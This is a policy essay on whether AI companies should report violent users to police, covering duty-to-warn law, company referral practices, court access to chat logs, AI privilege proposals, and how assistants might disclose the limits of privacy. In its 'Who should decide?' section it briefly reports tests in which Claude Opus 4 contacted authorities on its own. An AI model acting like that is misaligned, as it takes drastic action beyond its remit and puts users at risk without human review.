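Under its current standard, published in April 2026, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

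The two parts of this standard are hard to reconcile. "Imminent" normally means something is about to happen, but a reviewer who knows neither the target nor the date has little way of telling. The flexible criteria look designed for someone like Van Rootselaar, whose attack came eight months after her ban, but a strict reading of "imminent" might still exclude her. OpenAI hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell which reading its reviewers use.

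Anthropic's privacy policy is worded more broadly. It allows the company to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The policy permits such reports but doesn't commit the company to making them, and the company may be more cautious in practice than the wording requires.

| | What triggers it | Identifiable victim needed? | Must the danger be imminent? | Is action compulsory? |
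|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, therapists | A serious threat that the patient has voiced | Yes | No | Yes |
| Washington, therapists | A danger the therapist should foresee | No | No | Yes |
| Supreme Court of Canada | A clear risk of death or serious injury | Yes, but a group is enough | Yes | No, only permitted |
| OpenAI | A credible risk of harm to others | No | Yes | By company policy, not by law |
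| Anthropic | A need to prevent serious harm to people or property | No | Not mentioned | No, only permitted |

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for any earlier quarter. So nobody outside OpenAI knows whether referrals have risen since Tumbler Ridge. The company linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but it could have chosen the two most favorable cases.

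Two other numbers would be more informative. One is how often the police found a weapon, a plan or a frightened victim when they followed up a referral. The other is how many users OpenAI reviewed, decided not to refer, and later learned had hurt someone. The police have most of the information needed for the first number, and OpenAI could ask them for it.

### A diary that reached the police

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had gotten a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff in Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law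 against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for November 2.

Anthropic's decision to report looks reasonable on these facts. She had named a target and had a new gun. Nobody reading those two messages could have known that she thought of them as diary entries, and if she had meant it, the deputies would have had no chance to prepare without a warning.

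The charge is harder to defend. Threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one, and she may have done neither. Florida's law covers threats that someone sends or posts where another person can view them. A court could find that this includes a chat with Claude, since Anthropic's staff can read it and did. But a person who writes in what she thinks is a diary isn't trying to frighten anyone, and the sheriff's office wouldn't have heard about the threat if Anthropic hadn't reported it. Treating her like someone who had emailed it to the sheriff would ignore the difference between telling a confidant and telling a victim.

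The Tarasoff duty to protect exists to keep someone safe, and a therapist can meet it without anybody going to prison. But when a company reports a user to the police, it gives up control over what happens next. Officers might check on the user, offer help, take away a gun or make an arrest. The company has no way to ask for protection without punishment, and its reviewers should take that into account. Lawmakers could help by limiting how prosecutors may use a confidence that a company disclosed to prevent harm, unless there is other evidence of a real plan.

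### Which laws already apply

AI companies in North America mostly report violent users voluntarily. American law on electronic communications lets service providers give messages to the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits found that OpenAI hadn't shown that this law applies to ChatGPT. Canada's private-sector privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then promptly send written notice to the person whose information it disclosed.

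Newer laws on chatbots deal mainly with suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. New York has a similar law. Neither law requires a company to tell the police about a user who might attack someone else.

The closest thing to a duty to warn in American internet law concerns child sexual abuse images. A provider that learns of them must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the law deliberately doesn't require it to look for them. If the government forced companies to search everyone's files, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and the searches could then violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A duty to report violent users would face the same difficulty.

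The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law was written with social networks and web hosts in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### The argument for a legal duty

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that the reasoning in Tarasoff fits AI companies quite well. The companies have special knowledge of a danger, because people tell their products things they tell nobody else, and the companies can act on it. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn. It would apply only after a company's software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case, and it could begin with the most serious and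 credible threats.

A legal duty would also make companies accountable. At present, each company writes its own standard, can change it at any time and doesn't have to explain its decisions. A law would set the same minimum for all of them, and the public could debate it. Lior adds that it would spare courts some technical arguments about whether a chatbot is a defective product. A jury could instead consider whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it.

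Lior also thinks the duty would be easier to justify for AI than for therapists, because AI companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. This is the least convincing part of the argument. The Tarasoff judges worried about confidentiality because people need it to speak honestly, and a frightened mother needs it just as much when she talks to an AI. Her weaker legal protection there doesn't justify sharing her messages and is a reason to be careful with them.

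The case of Jonathan Gavalas shows a problem with the trigger. He killed himself in October 2025 after becoming attached to Google's Gemini chatbot, and his father is suing the company. According to the lawsuit, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If no employee read those flags, Lior's narrow duty wouldn't have applied, although leaving 38 flags unread seems worse than misjudging one. Under that duty, a company could lower its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers. Lior recognises that a duty might tempt companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to have little patience with companies that deliberately avoid finding out.

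### The argument against it

False reports are the most obvious drawback. Serious violence is so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly harmless people, and human reviewers can only partly correct this. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians expected to be violent, and compared them with matched patients who had raised no such concern. Over six months, 53% of the patients who had raised concern were violent, compared with 36% of the others. A reviewer who has only a transcript would probably be less accurate than those clinicians, who had met their patients.

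A duty to warn would probably tilt the errors further towards reporting harmless users. A company that fails to report a murderer faces lawsuits, hearings and bad publicity, whereas a harmless user who gets a visit from the police is unlikely to sue and may not know who reported him. In child protection, for example, American agencies received about 4.3 million reports in 2022. They looked into the cases of about 3.1 million children and found that fewer than one in five were victims of abuse or neglect. Some of the other families needed help, but many just went through an investigation.

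A visit from the police can be dangerous, especially for someone who is mentally ill. In about a fifth of the fatal police shootings in the Washington Post's database, the person who died had shown signs of mental illness. A report about the man who thinks his neighbour is gassing him could save the neighbour, but it could also send armed officers to the door of someone who already believes people are coming to kill him.

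A duty to warn would also stop some people from talking. The mother already fears that the authorities will take her baby, and the man who is attracted to children may have told nobody else. Both are more likely to get help if they can confide somewhere first. A duty as narrow as Lior's wouldn't cover either of them, because neither has threatened anyone. But people rarely read the statutes, and they would remember a headline about a woman arrested because of her diary. The Johns Hopkins clinic suggests how completely patients could stop talking when the rule is broad and they know about it.

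Finally, a duty to report could turn into the policing of thought. Companies have to read everyone's messages to find dangerous users, and a law that punishes them for missing one gives them a reason to read more. Once a reporting system exists, governments could also widen the list of reportable subjects. Freedom of thought includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, and a state that can't lawfully demand people's diaries might learn much the same things by making companies liable for failing to report what users tell an AI.

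These objections weigh more heavily against a broad duty than against a narrow one. If a reviewer believes that a man is going to Mill Lane on Friday with a gun, none of them is a good reason to do nothing. Mosk's version of the Tarasoff rule may therefore suit AI companies better than the majority's. A company would be liable if its staff had concluded that a user seriously endangered someone and then failed to act, but not for missing a danger that nobody could reliably predict. To stop companies from avoiding the duty by not reviewing flagged conversations, the law could separately require them to have a person read the most serious flags within a fixed time, and to publish how many they read and what they did.

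Mosk's version would still leave hard cases. The families and OpenAI disagree about what the company's staff concluded about Van Rootselaar, and employees who know that a written conclusion creates liability may avoid writing one.

### Who should decide?

The assistant is the only party present while the person is talking, so it can ask whether the former employee has a weapon. His answer may be more useful than anything a reviewer could work out later. But the assistant shouldn't decide alone to call the police. It can't check who is typing, so a teenager could get a classmate arrested by writing threats on the classmate's phone. A systematic error in a model's judgment would also recur across millions of conversations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities on its own when it had access to email, instructions to act boldly and evidence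 of serious wrongdoing by its users. Many people found this alarming, even though the wrongdoing was real within the fictional test scenarios.

Company reviewers can compare a case with others and look at what the user wrote last month. They are also the only people who can act quickly on a flag. But they work for a business with its own reasons to report too little or too much, and they may have little time. The OpenAI team that the Pulitzer Center described couldn't keep up with the disturbing material it already had.

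A clinician would be better at interpreting the mother's message correctly, and at noticing that a man's plot about gas in the floor may be a delusion. But Lidz and colleagues found that violence is hard to foresee even with clinical training. Clinicians may be most useful for ruling people out and suggesting something milder than calling the police. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user may need support. If a man is frightening but not yet dangerous, a call from his sister could do more good than a visit from an officer. It could also go badly if he is angry with her, so someone should read the chat before the message goes out.

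Courts are too slow to handle an immediate threat and are better suited to deciding what happens after a report. In more than 20 American states, police can ask a judge to take away a person's guns temporarily, and in many of those states relatives can too. The judge has to see evidence and later hear the other side. The person stays free and gets no criminal record, so this procedure is a better fit for someone who has alarmed people but committed no crime. Canada has a similar one. Judges and juries will also review the companies' decisions afterwards, as they are about to do with Tumbler Ridge.

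No single party should make the whole decision. In the former employee's case, the assistant would ask him directly about Friday and refuse to help. If his answers didn't settle whether the danger was real, it would pass the conversation to a reviewer that night. The reviewer would check whether he had mentioned a weapon before, talk to a clinician if there was time, and call the police if the danger still looked real. The police could warn the manager, who might stay with a friend for the weekend. If the former employee owned a gun, the police could also ask a judge for an order.

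If nothing worrying comes up when the assistant questions the mother, a reviewer has nothing to pass on, and no one should be warned about her. If the software flags her anyway because of the words she used, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, and it shouldn't count against her the next time.

The former employee might not learn that anyone else had read his messages until an officer knocked on his door. Canadian law would at least require the company to notify him in writing. A separate question is whether the assistant should have told him that others might read his messages before he typed the address.

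## How private is the conversation, and what should the assistant say about that?

The former employee may have thought that only a machine would see his manager's address when he typed it. On a large commercial service, people can read a chat for reasons unrelated to preventing violence, and few users know who those people are.

### Who can read a chat

Safety reviewers normally open a chat because software has flagged it, but other people may read chats that haven't been flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that it also uses human review to improve its models.

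The former employee might hate the idea of a stranger grading the reply to his daydream, even though the contractor is very unlikely to know him. Users do benefit from the grading, since part of the contractors' job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. ChatGPT and Claude let people opt out of having their chats used for training, but opting out doesn't stop safety reviews.

Anyone who can open the account can read the conversation too, such as a husband who picks up an unlocked phone. Employers manage work accounts, and the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that Anthropic offers some employers' administrators tools for viewing chats. If the former employee had started writing about his manager on a work account, the manager might have found out.

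Deleting a chat helps keep it private, but the company may not erase its copy right away. OpenAI and Anthropic say they erase deleted chats from their servers within 30 days in most cases. OpenAI may keep them longer if it has banned the user or if the law requires it. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reported that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT users' queries. That order applied until September.

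### Police, courts and opposing lawyers

OpenAI says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a search warrant, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. According to the latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, requests for the content of chats almost doubled in six months.

| Government requests | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
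|---|---|---|---|
| For chats and files | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| For account details, such as a name | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 requests, but gave data in only one of the ten emergencies. Anthropic provided content in both of its cases. These figures exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges.

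The numbers are very small for a service with more than 900 million users. OpenAI also made over 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative in three months of 2026, so the police may now learn of a chat from OpenAI more often than they request one.

The police can also get chat logs without going through the company. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. In it, the defence lawyer Michael Price says that people often let officers look through their phones. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars did this, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me".

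In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager who sued several social media companies for harming his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his intimate ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he tried to understand something his father had said.

The three invented users could all face something similar without planning a crime. If the former employee sued for unfair dismissal, the firm's lawyers could ask for his chats about the manager. The mother's partner could try to use hers in a custody dispute. If the robbery victim identified the defendant in court, his lawyer might quote her views on his ethnic group to suggest that she would have picked any man from it.

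OpenAI (2026) says that in civil cases it notifies users before disclosing anything, where that is legally possible and appropriate, so they might at least get a chance to object.

### Why legal privilege rarely applies

Legal privilege keeps certain confidences out of court, such as what a client tells a lawyer or a patient tells a psychotherapist. It is stronger than an ordinary duty of confidentiality, which stops a professional from sharing what they were told but may not apply when a judge orders disclosure.

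The first American ruling on privilege and public AI services went against the user. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to work out a possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, but he later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collects their chats, trains on them and may disclose them to the authorities. He also found, with less certainty, that Heppner hadn't been seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it can't give any.

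Rakoff's point about the privacy policy matters most here, because it would apply equally to someone confessing a violent daydream. But other judges have reached different conclusions. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado found it reasonable to expect some privacy from an AI tool, even if the user knows that a company is storing the data. In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York case, Fischer (2026) agreed and blocked a subpoena for a man's ChatGPT records. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes a Michigan ruling that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", and that using one to prepare a case therefore doesn't count as telling an opponent. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that a Texas court also protected chat logs, but made the plaintiff reveal which case documents ChatGPT had received.

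All four rulings protected work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit. They wouldn't cover a mother writing about her baby. The main criticisms of *Heppner* are also about legal help. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that the ruling threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) points out that privilege already covers many exchanges with non-lawyers if a client needs them to get legal services.

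The mother's best argument would be that she was using the assistant as a therapist. Daily Journal's *California's companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records* suggests that California's psychotherapist privilege might cover some chatbot logs, depending on how people created and used them. Relying on that would be a considerable risk for her.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

OpenAI's chief executive argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the law should change to give conversations with AI the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to someone's life. His company would benefit from that change. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed, and such protection might have given it grounds to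 refuse.

The Arizona House of Representatives' one-sentence *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a chat privileged if the person would have had privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, told a committee that people need a "full and frank conversation" to get good medical or legal advice, according to News From The States. The bill then went to the state Senate's judiciary committee, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*. The bill would be hard to apply to the former employee, who wasn't clearly seeking advice. People tell such daydreams to both therapists and bartenders, but only the conversation with the therapist is privileged.

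eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) describes a federal bill to protect health data that people give to AI services. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports another federal proposal, the People-First Chatbot Act, which would require clear disclosures and safeguards.

Supporters of a legal privilege say that people hold back when they doubt their privacy. Nils Gilman makes this case in DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, arguing for an "AI interaction privilege" that would cover most private conversations with chatbots. The argument is strongest for people who can't afford therapy. A man who tells a therapist about his violent fantasies can usually keep them out of court, but he usually has no such protection if he can only afford a chatbot.

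The law professor Ira Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, replies that privilege protects relationships between people, in which the listener has an enforceable duty to keep quiet. The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* because nearly every state already had one and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Nobody has shown that an AI privilege is similarly necessary, and people already tell chatbots sensitive things without one. Robbins also warns that litigants could hide embarrassing material by passing it through a chatbot. Courts don't treat diaries as privileged, so it would be odd to protect the same words because someone typed them to an AI.

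The survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center gives Robbins some support, since far more users said they were honest with AI than said they trusted it with their privacy. That could change as more people read about chats turning up in court. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, raises a harder problem for Altman's proposal, which is that it is difficult to justify hiding chats from judges while the company examines them for its own purposes.

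Robbins prefers laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, with judges overseeing disclosure in emergencies. This seems to me the better place to start, because such laws would restrict the contractors as well as the courts, and a lawyer can't obtain a deleted chat. If a chat still exists, a judge can read it privately and withhold whatever is irrelevant to the case. But a judge might still read the former employee's fantasies, which a privilege would prevent.

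### Assistants that the company can't read

Some assistants can run entirely on the user's phone or computer. Others run on a company's servers inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates data while processing it, so even the company can't read it. If the company also keeps no readable copy, it can't give the conversation to the police or an opposing lawyer.

In their ordinary services, OpenAI and Anthropic have to see a question to answer it. The Daily Herald article says AI therefore has no equivalent of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, but Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, has launched an assistant called Confer that uses trusted execution environments.

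The drawback is that no reviewer can notice a danger. If the Florida woman who told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office had used such an assistant, nobody would have warned the deputies. The assistant could still ask about a weapon, refuse to help, urge her to call someone, and alert a friend she had chosen beforehand. But if it contacted the police automatically, no human could check the alarm first, and nearly all such alarms would be false. If it ran on her own computer, she could also replace the model with one that never refuses.

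Encryption would also make it harder for the company to learn from its assistant's mistakes, because its contractors couldn't grade the replies. And it doesn't protect a copy on an unlocked phone. Many of the chats in the Post's investigation reached a court that way.

The mother would lose very little by using a private assistant, and might speak more freely. The former employee's manager would be safer if the company could read the chats. A company can't offer privacy only to harmless users, because it would have to read everyone's chats to find out who is harmless.

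### Do people say less when someone may be watching?

People seem to avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by about 20%, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the readers who stayed away were probably avoiding suspicion rather than hiding a crime. But Penney couldn't observe their reasons, and changing interest in the news could also have affected the number of views.

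The evidence from therapy is more relevant. In a small study of outpatients, Taube and Elwork (1990) found that telling people more about the legal limits of confidentiality made some of them disclose less, including about socially unacceptable thoughts. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, teenagers were less willing to return to a doctor who mentioned exceptions to confidentiality than to one who promised complete secrecy. People who talked to Lucas and colleagues' virtual interviewer were more open when they believed no human was controlling it. A warning that staff may read the chat takes away some of the comfort of talking to a machine.

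Too much reassurance can also put people off. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) found that elaborate promises of confidentiality made people less willing to take part in a survey, perhaps because the promises led them to expect alarming questions. A long privacy notice at the start of every chat could have a similar effect on people who read it.

None of these experiments tested an AI confidant that warned users about human reviewers. A warning would probably deter some disclosures, including a few that could have prevented harm. But without one, the assistant gets those disclosures by leaving people with a false belief about who might read them.

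### When to mention the limits

Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must discuss the limits of confidentiality at the outset, unless that isn't feasible or would be harmful, and again if circumstances change. A therapist can do this before the client says anything private, but an assistant often can't, because the user may confess everything in the first message, as the mother does.

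The company therefore has to give the first warning, in a sentence or two that people see before they start typing. In 2025, OpenAI instead mentioned deep in a long blog post that it might refer users to the police. Al-Sibai describes the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some critics feared what armed officers might do to someone in a crisis. Others expected the monitoring to expand under pressure from governments, companies and the public.

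When a conversation becomes confessional, the assistant should add its own reminder that privacy is limited. If its first words to the mother were about staff and the police, she would think it was threatening her, so it should respond to her fear first. It can mention the limits once it has answered her, or sooner if she writes something like "I can only tell you this because nobody will know".

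The assistant should remind the former employee about privacy before asking whether his daydream has ever felt like more than imagining, because his answer could lead to a police visit. It could say, "Before I ask you something personal, you should know that this chat isn't completely private. People at the company that runs it may read it if they think someone could get hurt." He might then keep quiet about a real plan. Therapists accept the same risk when they explain the limits of confidentiality, and the assistant can still respond to what he does say.

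The assistant doesn't need to repeat the reminder every night, since people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. It should mention the limits again if something changes, for example if he gives an address and a date.

### "Will you tell anyone?"

On a service like ChatGPT, an accurate answer to this question might be: "I can't contact anyone from this chat, but I can't promise that nobody else will see it. Software checks chats for signs of danger, and staff may read one and call the police if they think someone is about to be hurt. People also read some chats to improve the service, and a court can order the company to hand them over." The assistant shouldn't say "No, this stays between us", because it can't guarantee that. "I may have to report you" is also misleading if the assistant can't report anybody, and it would greatly exaggerate the mother's risk.

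If the mother asks, the assistant can add that an unwanted image is very different from a plan to hurt someone, but it shouldn't guarantee what a reviewer would decide. If she doesn't want to say more, it can suggest a doctor or a helpline and encourage her to ask about their rules before she tells them everything.

The right wording depends on the product. An assistant with access to email could contact someone, so it couldn't truthfully say that it can't. On a work account, it should mention that the employer may be able to read the chats. On a device with no connection to a company, most of the sample answer would be false. A model can't learn all this from its training, because the same model may run inside many apps and the rules change, so the business that runs each app has to tell it accurately who can read the chats. If the assistant hasn't been told, it should say that it doesn't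 know who can see the conversation and suggest that the user check before going on.
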